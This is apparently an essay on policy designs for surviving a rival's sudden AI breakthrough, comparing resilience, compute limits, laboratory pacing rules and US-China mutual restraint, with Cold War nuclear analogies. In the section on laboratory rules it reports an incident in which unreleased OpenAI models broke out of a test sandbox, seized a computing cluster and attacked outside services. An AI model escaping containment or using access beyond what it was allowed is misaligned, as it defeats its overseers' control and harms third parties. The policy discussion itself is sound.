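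Warning still had some value. The United States added an option to launch under attack to its war plan in 1979, and later presidents have kept it. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, thought it would make an attack on the silos look riskier to Soviet planners. William Odom, a White House official, objected in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019) that the warning systems were "just not good enough". Surviving missiles are also useless if nobody can order their launch. Ford, in *Maximizing Decision Time for Nuclear Leaders*, therefore recommends more durable command and communications systems, and suggests that for decades neither superpower has had a credible option of riding out an attack.

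In the case of AI, a country would have to keep its power, communications, government and armed forces working after a rival gained an unexpected advantage, and keep developing AI of its own. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the designers of a silo knew roughly what kind of explosion it had to withstand, while nobody knows what a future AI system will be able to do.

### Resilience

RAND's version of riding out is the most direct. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that states will race for AGI because they expect whoever reaches it first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. Their priority is to avoid a disaster during the race, whatever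 course it takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it.

Karl Mueller describes the protective measures in more detail in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country can intercept attacks, disguise or harden its facilities, and keep spare capacity at home and among allies so that no single loss stops everything. Unlike a threat of retaliation, these measures are in place whatever the rival does. Before any attack, the government has to spend money on most of them, and strict security and duplicate facilities make AI development slower and less efficient. The government also has a great deal to protect, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Mueller adds that such defences deter poorly when an attacker loses little by trying an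 attack that will probably fail.

IFP applies the idea to the whole country. Its proposed Operation Patchlight, a three-year programme, would give AI security tools and free compute to the defenders of critical infrastructure so that they could repair flaws in open-source software before attackers used them. Another proposal would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of memory errors. IFP also wants extra protection for companies that store large numbers of passwords or manage other firms' systems, because an attacker who breaks into one of them can reach thousands of targets.

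To guard against biological attack, IFP proposes having DNA manufacturers screen their customers and orders. It also proposes stockpiling respirators, keeping factories ready to make countermeasures, and spending $80 million a year on sequencing samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics to catch new pathogens early. The sampling programme is itself a warning system, but it detects outbreaks, so it would work even if nobody had noticed the AI model that helped cause one.

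The most useful of these measures work against threats that nobody has identified. Code that rules out a type of memory error is safe from attacks that exploit it, whether they come from a criminal, a public AI model or a secret one, and a respirator can filter out an unknown pathogen. Patching, however, requires someone to find each flaw first. Defenders whose models are much weaker than the attacker's will miss some flaws, so patching still depends on defenders' models not falling too far behind.

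*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog's review of the Rideout strategy, mainly objects that riding out the transition might only postpone defeat if a rival's AI kept improving itself at machine speed. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, raises a similar worry about nuclear forces, that an attacker with better AI could overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next. The post estimates that the attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. Even on that pessimistic view, the defender would have years to act, provided it knew it had fallen behind.

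James Fearon, who wrote another chapter of the RAND volume, is more confident about nuclear forces. He argues that an attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and systems with no outside connection. If he is right, a nuclear state could count on surviving as a state. Its hospitals, banks and water plants have no such protection, so the general defences IFP proposes matter more for them.

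### Limits set beforehand

Barnett describes a stricter design in *The Closing Window*. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory to ensure they went only to those centres. They would also restrict research that could defeat the ban, such as work on making models generally more capable or training them across scattered clusters. People could still run existing models.

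The ban has to come before the first dangerous model because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of such a model has been deleted. In ordinary training, developers copy a model's weights (its internal numbers) onto many chips and save many versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival that it had. Under this design, a ban prompted by news that a dangerous model exists would therefore come too late.

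Barnett does not ask governments to impose the ban now. He wants preparations that would keep it possible:

- Governments would look for existing stockpiles of chips, at home and abroad.
- New chips would carry a device that reports their location, and would not work with it switched off.
- Small buyers would rent chips through the cloud instead of owning them.
- Export controls would keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections later.
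- Researchers would develop ways to check what work chips are doing that could withstand tampering by a state.

He argues for starting before anyone can identify the point of no return because he considers algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse. Preparing too early wastes some money, but if a government waits too long, a ban may no longer work. The government also cannot expect a clear signal of when to act, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many.

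Suppose that each year brings a 5 per cent chance of passing the point of no return unnoticed. A government that waited five years for better evidence would run a 23 per cent risk of losing the option. Waiting would make sense only if the preparations cost more than about a quarter of what the option was worth.

This argument supports cheap preparations much better than it supports the ban. The same reasoning would have favoured acting last year and will favour it next year, so a government cannot use it to decide when to stop preparing and start prohibiting. Restrictions can also be hard to withdraw once officials have the power to impose them. IFP requires that its own proposals not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

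A secret algorithm would weaken a compute limit, but a government could allow for that by setting the limit well below the amount it considers dangerous. With a tenfold margin, a rival that found a tenfold gain and obeyed the limit would only just reach the danger level. But even slow algorithmic progress would use up that margin in about two years. Barnett therefore thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research.

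Those limits are the hardest part to enforce. Barnett suggests that governments track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research programmes too.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would also delay superintelligence, in its case until 2040, but rather than restrict AI research, it would make all of it public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. If everyone complied, nobody could gain an advantage from a secret method. But a cheat could use the published methods too, and would then need to hide only a smaller cluster. Barnett's restrictions should lead to fewer discoveries, though anyone who made one illegally would have a strong reason to conceal it.

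### Rules that take effect inside laboratories

A laboratory's staff can notice its breakthroughs before anyone else can. Rules that depend on the laboratory's own measurements can therefore take effect before anyone outside detects anything.

IFP wants AI companies to publish much more about how much of their research AI does. They would report how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, how often a person reviews the work, and how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. IFP would leave most of this voluntary and have Congress require disclosure mainly about how companies manage the risks. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose a security incident in July 2026. Unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked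 outside services.

IFP wants CAISI to write if-then guidelines. Under these, if a model crossed a risk threshold while doing AI research, officials and the company would consider moving staff and chips to other work, such as safety research, defence against the new capability, or serving customers. IFP calls this "pacing", a term from a letter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. It says that progress under pacing might still be much faster than today's. IFP does not want anyone to commit to particular thresholds yet. It thinks the main benefit of the guidelines is that government and industry would already have a plan for the day after a sudden jump.

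A waiting period is simpler because it requires no agreement on what counts as dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make models more capable.

A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when progress is faster. If a company produced a new model every six months, a 14-day wait would add about 8 per cent to the cycle. If automated research produced one every 20 days, the same wait would add 70 per cent. Suppose a four-month recursion produced six such models. Six waits would add 84 days, so a government that would otherwise have responded four months too late would be a little over one month late. The 84 days is a maximum, because the company could continue research with its previous model during each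 wait.

These rules bind only the laboratories that adopt them or that a government can compel. A company that waits may fall behind one that does not, and a hostile state's laboratory would probably have no such rule. A company also has an interest in finding that its own model has not crossed a threshold. METR has already questioned whether Anthropic's July models stayed below a threshold.

IFP's disclosure plan also has an exception that would almost certainly cover a decisive new training method. IFP thinks leading developers in both countries already understand most of the technical measures it wants published, so publishing them would help a rival very little. But it accepts that some information about cutting-edge breakthroughs may be too valuable to release.

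Domestic rules can still help against a foreign threat. If an American laboratory makes a discovery first and tells its government, officials learn what a rival might soon find and can begin repairs before anyone else catches up, but they get no such help if the rival is first.

### Mutual restraint and assurance

Under MAIM, countries would keep the peace by threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from February 2026, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to sabotage each other's projects. The two countries could also work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr recommends that the United States avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others.

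Mazarr calls the design Resilient Equilibrium. Besides the promises, it includes better intelligence about foreign AI and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Its most important element is resilience, both for the AI industry and for society. He argues that peace in the Cold War came from each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, and that MAIM reverses this by making attacks on a rival's projects part of the system. If each country could absorb an attack on its AI industry and retaliate by other means, neither would have much reason to attack, even with poor information about the other's progress.

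Whether this would work depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, with some fields well ahead of others, and expects many of its advantages to take years to become products or weapons. In that case, no single moment would let one country dominate the other, so neither would need to strike preemptively. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change this by leaving one side facing strategic defeat. The two countries would then have to rely on their resilience to withstand the shock, and the promises would be hardest to keep when a missed warning could do the most harm.

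Promises are also easy to break. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges to be enough. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Both states might well prefer restraint to a race, but a state that could not tell whether the other was keeping its word might still race. In Gan's model of a pause, doubling the cost of monitoring left the two countries with no reason to start one.

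In their chapter of the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that AI is difficult to monitor because military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, whose common standards, such as separate hardware, would make military systems recognisable. That could help with monitoring weapons, but a better training method has no separate military version to recognise.

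### What the designs achieve as warning shrinks

The table assumes that a government has already adopted each design and then learns of a rival's breakthrough a year before it becomes dangerous, a month before, or not at all.

| Design | A year's warning | A month's warning | No warning | What someone must still observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Build defences against the particular threat | Repair the most exposed systems and hand out stored equipment | Existing defences limit the damage | Attacks and outbreaks as they happen |
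| Limits set beforehand | Lower the compute limit and search for untracked chips | Tighten controls at known sites | The limit blocks large declared runs, but not a small hidden one | Chips, the work they do, and researchers |
| Laboratory rules | Agree thresholds and test them | Move staff and chips to defence | The rules slow only the laboratories they bind | The laboratory's own models and research |
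| Mutual restraint | Negotiate inspections | Use existing contacts to calm a crisis | Earlier assurances reduce the pressure to strike first | Whether the other side is keeping its promises |

Resilience loses the least value as warning time shrinks, and it doesn't require the rival's cooperation. It reduces the harm a rival's breakthrough can do, but it doesn't stop the rival from getting ahead. Limits could in principle prevent the breakthrough, but they require far more observation.

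Even the resilience strategies include intelligence work. According to the anonymous review, the Rideout paper is inconsistent because it expresses doubt that states can reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet proposes a new intelligence centre to watch for dangerous uses of AI. The two positions are compatible for weapons that need visible factories, such as drones, but the criticism is fair for cyberattacks.

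Limits and mutual promises need verification. Inspectors would check whether chips were where their owner said and doing what the rules allowed, which is easier than working out from a chip count whether the owner had made a breakthrough. The verification technology is immature, and IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it.

One idea IFP describes is an AI inspector that would read a country's sensitive records, report only whether the country had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Like a human inspector who could read the code, it might detect a secret training method, but only at a declared site. Both sides would also have to trust it.

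IFP proposes a contest to find weaknesses in such systems. Teams would run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. IFP expects that, until the technology is ready, reliable international agreements would need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

The designs can also conflict. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack, but Barnett's proposal requires governments to gather chips where others can monitor them. A government that hid its data centres would make any agreement harder to verify, and might look as if it were preparing to break one. Governments could avoid some of this conflict by hardening sites at known locations, as they did with missile silos, which relied mainly on concrete and numbers for protection.

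### The case against permanent precaution

Precautions cost money every year, even when nothing happens. Some of the proposals are cheap by the industry's standards. IFP's minimum budget for CAISI, $84 million a year, and its pathogen surveillance programme together come to $164 million. That is about 0.4 per cent of what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. A single large data centre secure enough to protect model weights from the most capable spies would cost between $277 million and $345 million, according to a RAND estimate that IFP cites.

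Slower progress would probably mean giving up much more. Under the assumptions of Gan's model, a laboratory that moved half its research chips to safety work would slow its capabilities research by about 30 per cent. That might delay a dangerous model, but it would also delay new medicines and other benefits. The anonymous review criticises the Rideout paper for calling its strategy relatively cheap without enough evidence. Hardening and dispersing a whole industry could cost far more than IFP's smaller programmes.

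Without advance warning, a government may also spend money on the wrong defences. Mueller notes that China may have no interest in attacking American AI projects. It might prefer to let the United States succeed first, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, hardening data centres against missiles would not stop spies from copying the models. General defences reduce this problem, but a country cannot protect everything, so it has to set priorities based on who it thinks might attack and how.

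Precautions can also look threatening. Part of IFP's plan is to extend the American lead over China from about eight months to possibly two years or more, mainly by tightening controls on chips and the machines that make them. IFP argues that a longer lead would let American companies slow down for safety. But Chinese leaders might see this as an attempt to keep China permanently weaker, and respond by racing harder or hiding more of their work. Even purely protective measures can cause this reaction, because a country that can survive retaliation has less reason to avoid starting a conflict.

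### Measures that pay off anyway

IFP answers the cost objection by choosing measures that are cheap, or that bring clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. Secure software stops ordinary criminals. Stocks of respirators and faster detection of new pathogens would help in a natural pandemic. A government can decide to pay for these measures without first settling how likely an AI breakthrough is.

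Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a broader version of this argument. He compares AI competition to a marathon and measures a country's progress by its accumulated gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, closely connected systems will sometimes fail however well people run them. A country that recovers quickly could therefore overtake one that developed better AI first. If better resilience let one country's economy grow 1 percentage point faster each year than an otherwise equal rival's, it would be roughly a fifth larger after 20 years.

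This reply works well for secure software and public health, but much less well for more ambitious measures. Hidden data centres would be useful mainly if someone attacked them, and a ban on large training runs would give up real benefits if the danger never came. Disclosure falls in between because it helps researchers and officials understand AI but may also help competitors. Monitoring equipment could have other uses, such as proving that a chip has not been smuggled.

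### What warning is still for

Even a well-prepared government would want warning so that it could target its defences better. It could repair the systems a new kind of attack would hit first, or replace a threatened cipher before an enemy could break it. It would also know when to lift temporary precautions, which matters when they slow down useful research.

As Burr describes, the US National Security Council's planning staff noted in 1960 that bombers, unlike missiles, could be called back after take-off. A warning was enough to justify putting bombers in the air, but the planners thought it essential not to launch missiles on a false alarm. For AI, lengthening waiting periods in domestic laboratories or asking a rival for an inspection would be like sending up the bombers, while attacking a foreign data centre would be like launching the missiles.

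Resilience makes it easier to limit the first response to reversible steps, because the country can withstand being wrong for a while. Barnett's plan depends more on good information, since its preparations are fairly cheap but the ban would be expensive. He wants governments to track AI capabilities at home and abroad so that they know when to impose the ban. He suggests placing permanent inspectors in domestic laboratories and, to track foreign ones, having governments exchange information about their data centres and unreleased models. That exchange would require a rival to be willing to report a breakthrough it could have kept secret.
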